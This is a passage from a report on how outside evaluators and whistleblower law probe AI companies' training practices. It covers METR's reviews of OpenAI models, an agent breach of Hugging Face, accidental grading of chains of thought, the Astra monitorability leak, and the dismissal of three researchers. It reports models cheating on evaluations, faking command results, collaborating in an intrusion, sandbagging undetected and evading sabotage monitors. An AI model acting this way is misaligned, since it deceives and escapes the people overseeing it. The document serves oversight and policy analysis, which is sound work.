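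## What staff tell outside evaluators, and what they do not know

Some insiders describe a company's training with its permission. Before a release or after an accident, a developer may let an outside evaluator question its staff and see material that is never made public. The evaluator can ask staff to explain their answers. But the company controls who speaks and what the evaluator may publish, and even an honest employee can report only the errors that someone has noticed.

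### The GPT-5 checklist

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It tested the model's abilities and had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance (deliberately doing badly to look less capable). METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

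METR's Lucas Sato explained on LessWrong that the published evaluation omits the checklist's specific language. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, but readers cannot see exactly which facts OpenAI confirmed.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. That conclusion relied on reading the model's reasoning, so it depended partly on OpenAI's assurance that training had not taught the model to disguise that reasoning.

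### What METR could not check about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR explained the problem more fully in June 2026, when it evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the model and its raw chain of thought, along with updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

METR's main test measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. Sol cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

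METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse. It credited three of OpenAI's practices: not training against the chain of thought, monitoring the model's use inside the company, and telling METR about incidents. METR had some evidence of its own for the first, because Sol also misbehaved fairly openly in METR's tests. A model that had learned to hide its intentions would probably have been less open.

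This evidence will get weaker if later models appear to behave better. METR warned that such models may simply have learned to evade monitoring, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, including those that relied most on what staff had told it. METR advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

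### Six days at OpenAI

METR got much deeper access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also received a copy of the agents' main message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

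The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They also could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

Talking to staff helped the investigators get better data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts. They asked how OpenAI had chosen these and learned that staff had searched for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, a method that could miss agents that had done other things. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

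METR could test some of what it learned, but for other facts it had to take OpenAI's word.

| What METR reported | Where it came from | How far METR checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity | METR's own test | It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them |
| The main board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory, OpenAI's package service | OpenAI's estimate | It found the estimate plausible but did not investigate carefully |
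| OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts | OpenAI's assurance | It noticed no sign of redaction |
| OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases | One OpenAI researcher | It did not investigate, because the question was outside the agreed scope |

Only the last row is about training. It could be important because it may explain why hundreds of agents took instructions from one another. But the seven questions METR and OpenAI had agreed on did not include how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model, calling it intellectual property.

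Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. To address this, METR stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had not removed anything important to METR's conclusions without the report saying so. This safeguard is useful because, if OpenAI had removed something important, readers would at least learn that it was missing, even if they could not learn what it was.

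METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. Future access is a more serious concern. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in after serious incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for the admission, but it suggests that a company can influence a report even without removing any text.

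### Better than a press release, weaker than a record

When a company announces that it "does not train on the chain of thought", the press officer who wrote the sentence may never have seen a reward function, and several lawyers may have edited it. If an engineer who worked on the training run tells an evaluator the same thing, the evaluator can ask which runs and graders the statement covers and how the engineer knows, then ask a colleague the same questions. An engineer whose name the evaluator knows also has a professional reputation to lose, often among the same small group of researchers.

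The engineer's statement is still weaker evidence than the reward code or the training logs. People forget details, and they tend to describe how a system should work when they haven't looked at what it did. The company can also choose a speaker who knows little about the embarrassing parts of a training run. METR requested its interviews, but OpenAI arranged them. METR's partner Redwood acknowledged this when it thanked the company for its help. An evaluator also has less freedom to publish its doubts if the company approves the text and can end the access.

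Investigators need records to check what staff tell them, but they also need staff to explain the records, which can be unreliable. METR found that at least 96 of its transcripts contained faked results, because agents had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests. There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes and often gave charitable interpretations of what the studied agents had done. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

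### Employee-like access and the White House accord

Sam Altman said on 12 September 2026 that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates for whistleblowers. Such access could let an evaluator read the reward code instead of asking an engineer what was in it.

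The value of giving evaluators employee-level access would depend on which employee's permissions they received. OpenAI has limited many of its staff to the projects they were cleared for, so an evaluator with an ordinary employee's permissions might not see the relevant training run. If evaluators also had to sign a confidentiality agreement like an employee's, they might not be free to describe what they saw, which could leave outsiders knowing little more than they do now.

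On 29 September Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
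- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The third layer could give outsiders a reason to question staff about training, since the controls they assess are supposed to operate during training. But none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, specifies what employees may tell an auditor or protects an employee who says more than the company wanted. The auditor reports the findings to the board, so the public may not hear them. An evaluator who published them anyway could lack the legal protection that some employees have.

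The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

Two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their alleged handling of sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for one of the evaluators investigating the breach. Employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say have good reason to tell evaluators less.

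### Errors that staff had not noticed

Better access and stronger protection would not reveal facts that nobody at the company knows. For example, an error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. Anthropic traced it to tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. An engineer who worked on ordinary coding tasks could have checked their own reward code carefully and found nothing wrong.

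The error went unnoticed through the training of three models, including Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, though the exposure might have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets.

Anthropic had already found a similar, smaller mistake. Redwood Research points out that the Opus 4.6 system card disclosed this technical error, which had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. At the time, Anthropic had not noticed the larger error affecting the same model. A reader could reasonably have taken the disclosure as a sign that Anthropic had checked thoroughly.

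In an earlier case, Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's chain of thought to its oversight process, apparently because the company had not been clear internally about whether it wanted to avoid this. When a policy is that unclear, two employees could sincerely give an evaluator opposite answers about it.

### OpenAI finds the same mistake

After Anthropic's disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. Redwood had heard that people at OpenAI were putting a lot of effort into this. They may well have been, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic.

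When OpenAI scanned past runs with an automated system it had built to detect training on the chain of thought, it found that some graders, the AI models that score each attempt, had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened in 1.5% of episodes for one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered this only after the runs were over, so an employee who had earlier assured METR that these models were unaffected would have been wrong.

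OpenAI argued that the mistake had probably done little harm. Showing graders the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Redwood mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

The remaining doubt was about rare behaviour. Suppose a model wrote that it wanted power in one of every 1,000 affected episodes, and the grader marked it down. The model could learn to stop writing such things without a visible change in its average monitorability. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They also could not reveal how much reinforcement learning the company had done, which Redwood needed to know to judge whether a tiny pressure could add up to a large effect.

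Redwood therefore considered how far to trust the staff. OpenAI's case looked very reasonable if Redwood gave them the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if it assumed that the company had reported selectively to reassure readers. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to the post before publishing it, which was a good result for permitted disclosure. But the reviewers still had to take some of the most important facts on trust.

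### The value of an honest assurance

An honest assurance is only as good as the search behind it. In a hypothetical example, there is a 20% chance that a reward process has seen a model's chain of thought by mistake. Staff always report a fault they know about, but without a systematic check they notice only a quarter of such faults. They would then give a clean assurance 75% of the time if the fault existed, and 100% of the time if it did not:

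odds after the assurance = 0.25 × (0.75 ÷ 1) ≈ 0.19

The probability is still about 16%, so the assurance barely lowered it, even though nobody lied. If staff had run a scan that catches 95% of such faults, the same assurance would have lowered it to about 1%.

Inspecting 100 random inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% fault, but it would miss a fault in 1.5% of inputs about 22% of the time, and a fault in 0.01% about 99% of the time. Redwood suggests a test that is easier to run at scale, which is to change only the chain of thought in finished episodes and see whether the reward changes. An evaluator could ask staff to run this test on every type of training task and share the results.

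## The Astra leak and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 September 2026, The Information published a leak about the design of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. Unlike OpenAI's own disclosure that graders had read some of its models' reasoning, the leak came out at a time and in a form the company did not choose. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on keeping models' reasoning readable. All three deny leaking the story, and OpenAI did not accuse them of it in its public statements.

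### A model that does more before it writes

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* relied on a person with knowledge of Astra's development. According to this source, a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. Researchers call the technique "recurrent depth" and a model that uses it a "looped transformer".

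A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, an ordinary model passes the text so far through a stack of layers once. Its depth is the number of calculations it can do one after another in that pass. Hard problems need more steps than one pass allows, so the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back on later passes. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem.

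A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, but requires storing only half as many layers. This can make a model cheaper for a given level of performance.

It can also make the chain of thought less informative, because the reasoning a model does between tokens exists only as numbers that people cannot read directly. Suppose a plan to cheat on a task takes 12 steps of reasoning. If the model can do only three steps in one pass, it has to write down at least three intermediate results, and a monitor may notice one of them. If it can do all 12, it could carry out the plan without writing anything incriminating.

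Adding ordinary layers has a similar effect, so looping is not uniquely dangerous. But *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) points out that a developer cannot deepen an ordinary model after training it, whereas a looped model may be able to use extra loops. Huginn, a small academic model that averaged 32 loops in training, could make use of 64.

### OpenAI's reply

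About four hours after the story appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained on X of "confused reporting". He said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He agreed that monitorability was declining, but said the reasons did not depend on changes to the architecture.

Hashim noted that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Joshua Achiam wrote that he would neither confirm nor deny the report.

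Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, came closer to a denial. He wrote that it would be a dark day when a leading developer trained a large "recurrent" model, and that this day had not come. But he may have meant an older kind of recurrent model that, unlike a looped transformer, carries an unreadable memory forward through the whole text.

Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, treated OpenAI's use of looping as established. He reported that Pachocki and several colleagues had said OpenAI limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm that OpenAI used it, but Pachocki's own post did not mention looping.

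An auditor could easily check Pachocki's figure. Redwood Research has proposed a measure of depth that people can calculate from a model's architecture, training recipe and planned settings, even before training starts. Outsiders had none of these for Astra, so they had to take Pachocki's word.

The figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments suggesting that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without written reasoning. Doubling the layers is equivalent to about 2.6 such increases (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2), so the model could handle tasks about six times as long. This estimate is rough because the experiments had several confounders and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

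Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, also noted that Pachocki had described Astra's current depth, but that OpenAI might have built in a "dial" it could easily turn up later. He wanted to know whether more loops would make the model more capable, and whether Astra's ability to reason without writing had already jumped above the trend.

### The measurements published with Astra

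OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and answered part of Greenblatt's question. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes more than 25 pages to monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's main finding, a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

One set of tests measured controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text should look like. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the success rates were:

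- GPT-5.5 Thinking: 1.7%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 16.1%
- GPT-6 Astra: 60.9%

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Korbak said that the monitors OpenAI used in practice also read a model's actions and still worked reliably.

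OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but a model that reveals less might draw fewer flags for that reason alone.

The UK AI Security Institute tested how much Astra could do without written reasoning. It estimated a time horizon of 30 minutes on mathematics, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gave a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, using a broader set of tasks. The researchers behind that estimate had previously predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

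### OpenAI's explanations

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
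- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pre-training makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

None of these was a change in architecture. Korbak, who was investigating the cause, also blamed a jump in intelligence. He reported that controllability had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

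OpenAI gave architecture a larger role two months later. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a research post of 10 November with 15 authors, examined how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. It found that "some architectural changes" and better prediction of text in pre-training improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers called their measures of both abilities imperfect, but concluded that monitoring would get harder as models became more intelligent.

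The November research shows that a model's design can affect how much it needs to write. This supports the mechanism behind the leaked claim but doesn't establish that Astra used recurrent depth. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cited the OpenAI research on 5 December but still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

### How much of the leak OpenAI confirmed

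| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's | OpenAI's measurements | Confirmed |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information's source; Kahn's report | OpenAI did not plainly confirm or deny it |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement | An auditor could check it from the design |
| Recurrent depth caused much of the drop in monitorability | Outsiders' suspicion | Pachocki and Korbak attributed the drop to other causes |
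| Developers will use many more loops in future | Forecasts | Nobody knows |

The leak was probably right about the technique. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance that Astra used it was initially 50%. Suppose also that OpenAI would avoid a plain denial 95% of the time if the claim was true and 40% of the time if it was false, since companies often refuse to discuss their designs. The lack of a plain denial then raises the probability to about 70%.

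The measured drop in monitorability is weaker evidence of recurrent depth, because more capable models were likely to become harder to monitor anyway. If a drop was 90% likely with recurrent depth and 60% likely without it, the drop raises the probability of recurrent depth from about 70% to about 78%. A single configuration file would be much better evidence, and a regulator such as the EU's AI Office could ask for one.

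### The argument over how much it matters

Greenblatt's first reaction was that the reported change might be "the single worst development" for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that investigators had needed the models' chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face breach.

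Many critics were more worried about precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other developers might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not. The step was also awkward for Pachocki because, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, he had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. Greenblatt, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, another of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, also signed it.

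There were good reasons to be calmer. The largest looped model described in the academic literature used only two loops, and some experiments became unstable beyond a handful of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* called Pachocki's figure reassuring. It argued that twice GPT-4's depth was probably not enough for a model to plan a robust way of faking the results of its commands to help it hide from monitors, though ten or twenty times might be. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute was more sceptical of such limits and said a cap on depth is useful only if it is very low.

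These disagreements are mostly about the future, and The Information's source had no special knowledge of it. An insider could know that Astra used recurrent depth without knowing whether a rival would use fifty times as much.

Achiam objected to the reporting itself because he thought publishing technical methods helped other developers copy them. He thought only an extraordinary public interest could justify it. The design would probably count as a trade secret under the principles of the right-to-warn letter, so an insider should first use any adequate channel for private reports. Academics had already published similar methods, but a rival would still learn that OpenAI found one worth using in a frontier model.

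The leak was also less beneficial than it first appeared, because OpenAI published the drop in monitorability two days later. But the leak gave outsiders a possible cause to investigate and led Pachocki to disclose a figure for depth.

### Three dismissals

Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang on Thursday 1 October. The researchers wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had dismissed them "last week", and the company used the same words the next day. The dismissals therefore happened between Monday 28 September and 1 October.

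Korbak had worked on Astra's monitorability and had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni tested models for misalignment and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI initially said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work. On 9 October it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, as CBS News reported. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not identify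 the information it said they had mishandled.

The researchers gave their account in an open letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they were not the source of The Information's story and did not know who was. They said they had no reason to leak it, because the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs.

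The denial is weak evidence by itself, because a leaker would probably issue the same one. The reason they gave is somewhat stronger evidence. Korbak and Wang had publicly called for such limits after the leak, and a story suggesting that OpenAI had already abandoned restraint could make rivals less willing to agree to them. But someone who wanted limits might also leak to create pressure for them.

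Even after their dismissal, the three researchers wrote only of "supposed" new architectures. They must have known more about Astra's design than outsiders did, but their letter doesn't settle whether Astra used recurrent depth.

Each of them described a different dispute with OpenAI.

| Researcher | What the dispute was about | Researcher's explanation | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing | His messages, METR's copies and the policies in force on each date |
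| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | The IT requests and the time of her report |
| Balesni | Work with other companies on monitorability | Board members and executives knew of the work; he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details | The materials he sent and his messages to managers |

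Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason verbally, not in writing. Wang's explanation is the easiest to check, because an IT department normally keeps dated records of requests. The letter went to people who could ask to see those records, so inventing the requests would have been risky. OpenAI also took some risk by publicly accusing named employees of misconduct, since they could challenge a false accusation in court. Wang's and OpenAI's accounts could both be true if Wang opened the email by accident and OpenAI still considered this a violation.

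### Phones and disappearing messages

According to Constantin, OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The researchers said they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Korbak had a professional reason to contact Greenblatt, who had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, so their contact was not suspicious in itself. Greenblatt's public response to the leak also gives some reason to doubt that the researchers had told him about Astra's design. He asked basic questions about the design and wondered whether the reporting was accurate, though someone who knew the answers might have done the same to protect a source.

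Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak too, because many people use them for ordinary privacy. If 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers used them in such chats, a leaker would be only 1.5 times as likely as an innocent researcher to use them. Finding them would raise a 20% suspicion of leaking to about 27%. The setting may also have erased messages that could show what the researchers shared, which would make it harder for OpenAI to prove a breach or for the researchers to disprove one.

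Checking personal phones could deter reports that have nothing to do with leaks. Employees generally expect that a company can inspect its own laptops, but a personal phone may also contain conversations with a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator. Someone considering a report now has to choose between keeping messages that an employer might read and deleting them, which might look suspicious. Even if the three agreed to an inspection, a colleague might reasonably worry about what would happen to someone who refused.

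### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November.

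The lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to maintain its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. According to the letter, the pause covered training, testing and the use of tools.

The lawmakers were premature in calling the three "apparent whistleblowers", because they were still asking what the three had shared. Korbak and Balesni describe what they did as authorised work with outsiders, which is different from reporting a danger, and Wang's dispute was about an email account. The three could still have suffered retaliation for their views on safety, whatever protection the law gave them.

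A useful answer from OpenAI would describe the type of information in each case without revealing the information itself. OpenAI could say, for example, whether it concerned a model's design, the timing of a release or an internal disagreement about safety. Outsiders could then judge whether the breach was serious, though they would still need evidence that it happened.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

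In 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, over his handling of information. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and methods. By his account, he shared the memo with members of the board after a major security incident, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning.

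OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with outside researchers months earlier after removing confidential material. When he asked what was confidential about it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He considered this timeline already public and said that sharing such documents for feedback was normal at the company.

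Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the security memo. OpenAI denied that the security concerns he had raised led to his departure. He refused to sign the exit papers, giving up equity worth close to $1 million, which suggests that he valued being free to speak but doesn't prove his account of what OpenAI told him in private.

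In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of breaking its information rules. Aschenbrenner and Balesni said they had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and Aschenbrenner and Korbak believed they had followed the norms of the time. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, though, his case is stronger evidence of retaliation, because OpenAI explicitly linked his dismissal to a warning he had sent the board. None of the three researchers dismissed in 2026 has described OpenAI making a similarly direct statement.

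### What the evidence says about motive

OpenAI may have found a real breach of its rules. It may have been looking for The Information's source and read private messages uncharitably. Or it may have wanted to remove people whose work with outsiders had become inconvenient. It could have had several of these motives, particularly if different executives took part in the decision.

The timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations very well. The dismissals came about four weeks after the leak, but a leak might lead a company to investigate everyone's contacts and find an unrelated breach. They also came about a month after METR's report, when Korbak and Balesni had good reasons to talk to outsiders. More contact makes both mistakes and friction with managers more likely.

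OpenAI's general support for safety research is not strong evidence either, because a company can value that research and still dismiss someone for disagreeing about a particular model. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He may be right, but this is his interpretation. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported the same basic disagreement, in which the researchers alleged they were punished for being outspoken and the company cited sensitive information.

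Comparing the researchers' treatment with that of other employees would help more. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had also dismissed engineers who shared similar material with suppliers or friends at other companies. If it had only warned them, the harsher treatment of safety researchers would need explaining. The investigation file might also show when OpenAI began looking into each researcher and whether it already suspected a particular breach or searched until it found one.

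It is reasonable to think that OpenAI found something it considered a violation, but not to assume without those records that the violation fully explains the dismissals. No public evidence connects any of the three to the Astra leak.

### Why colleagues may stay quiet anyway

A colleague deciding whether to speak has to estimate the risk without knowing why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The colleague might think there is an 80% chance that they broke an important rule and a 20% chance that OpenAI punished them for talking to outsiders. If OpenAI did punish them for that, the colleague might expect a frank conversation with an evaluator to carry a 10% chance of dismissal. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. For someone who stands to lose $5 million in pay and equity, this is an expected loss of $100,000, while the personal benefit of telling the evaluator one more fact is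 close to zero.

Even if its decision was justified, OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving employees a clear rule to follow. When the offence is unspecified, they have reason to avoid anything that resembles what the three were doing. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. It also urged OpenAI to keep its public commitment to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

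Nobody has measured how many colleagues have become more cautious. The researchers, who had an interest in describing the consequences as serious, said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Some employees may also have been angry enough to speak more openly.

Even a small change could affect what evaluators learn about training. For example, METR learned from one researcher's remark outside the agreed scope that OpenAI had sometimes trained agents to collaborate. A more cautious employee might have answered only the agreed questions, and METR would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

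## California's SB 53 and the US law around it

Colleagues of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had to guess what the company would tolerate. Employees in California also have some legal protection that doesn't depend on company policy. Part of it comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025. Its whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 (State of California, *California § 1107*, 2025).

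SB 53 lets employees report many more safety problems than before. It is less useful for facts about training, because whether employees can report a fact often depends on a document the company wrote.

### Reports that a company broke the law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers in every industry from punishing an employee for disclosing information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of law. The employee is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

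Before SB 53, this offered little to someone worried about AI training, because hardly any laws governed it. *California SB 53* (2025) created several new duties. A large developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their largest models, or about how they manage that risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

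A company that fails in one of these duties breaks the law, so any employee can report the failure under section 1102.5. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that employees have legal protection for the first time when they correct a company's statements about its safety framework, but only in reports to the authorities.

### Warnings about dangers that break no law

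SB 53 also protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but only when they come from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists who may receive their warnings.

| | Report of a violation | Warning of a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Any employee | Covered employees only |
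| What the employee must reasonably believe | The company broke a law or regulation | The company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk |
| Who may receive it | A government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

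It is unclear how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who maintains a reward function may be the first to notice a fault in it, but might have no formal responsibility for catastrophic risks.

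The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
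- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI objects that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. It would also exclude hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, and a cyberattack of any size that a person directed.

Most worries about training are several steps away from such an incident. Suppose a safety researcher learns that a reward function has had access to a model's chain of thought. The researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that this taught the model to hide its intentions, and a 5% chance that a model which hides them will cause a catastrophe. The combined chance is 0.5%. Many people would consider that alarmingly high, but the act doesn't specify how probable a harm must be for a risk to be "material" or a danger "substantial". The researcher would have to speak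 without knowing whether a court would agree that the risk was high enough.

Even a protected warning might achieve little. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### Contracts and the anonymous channel

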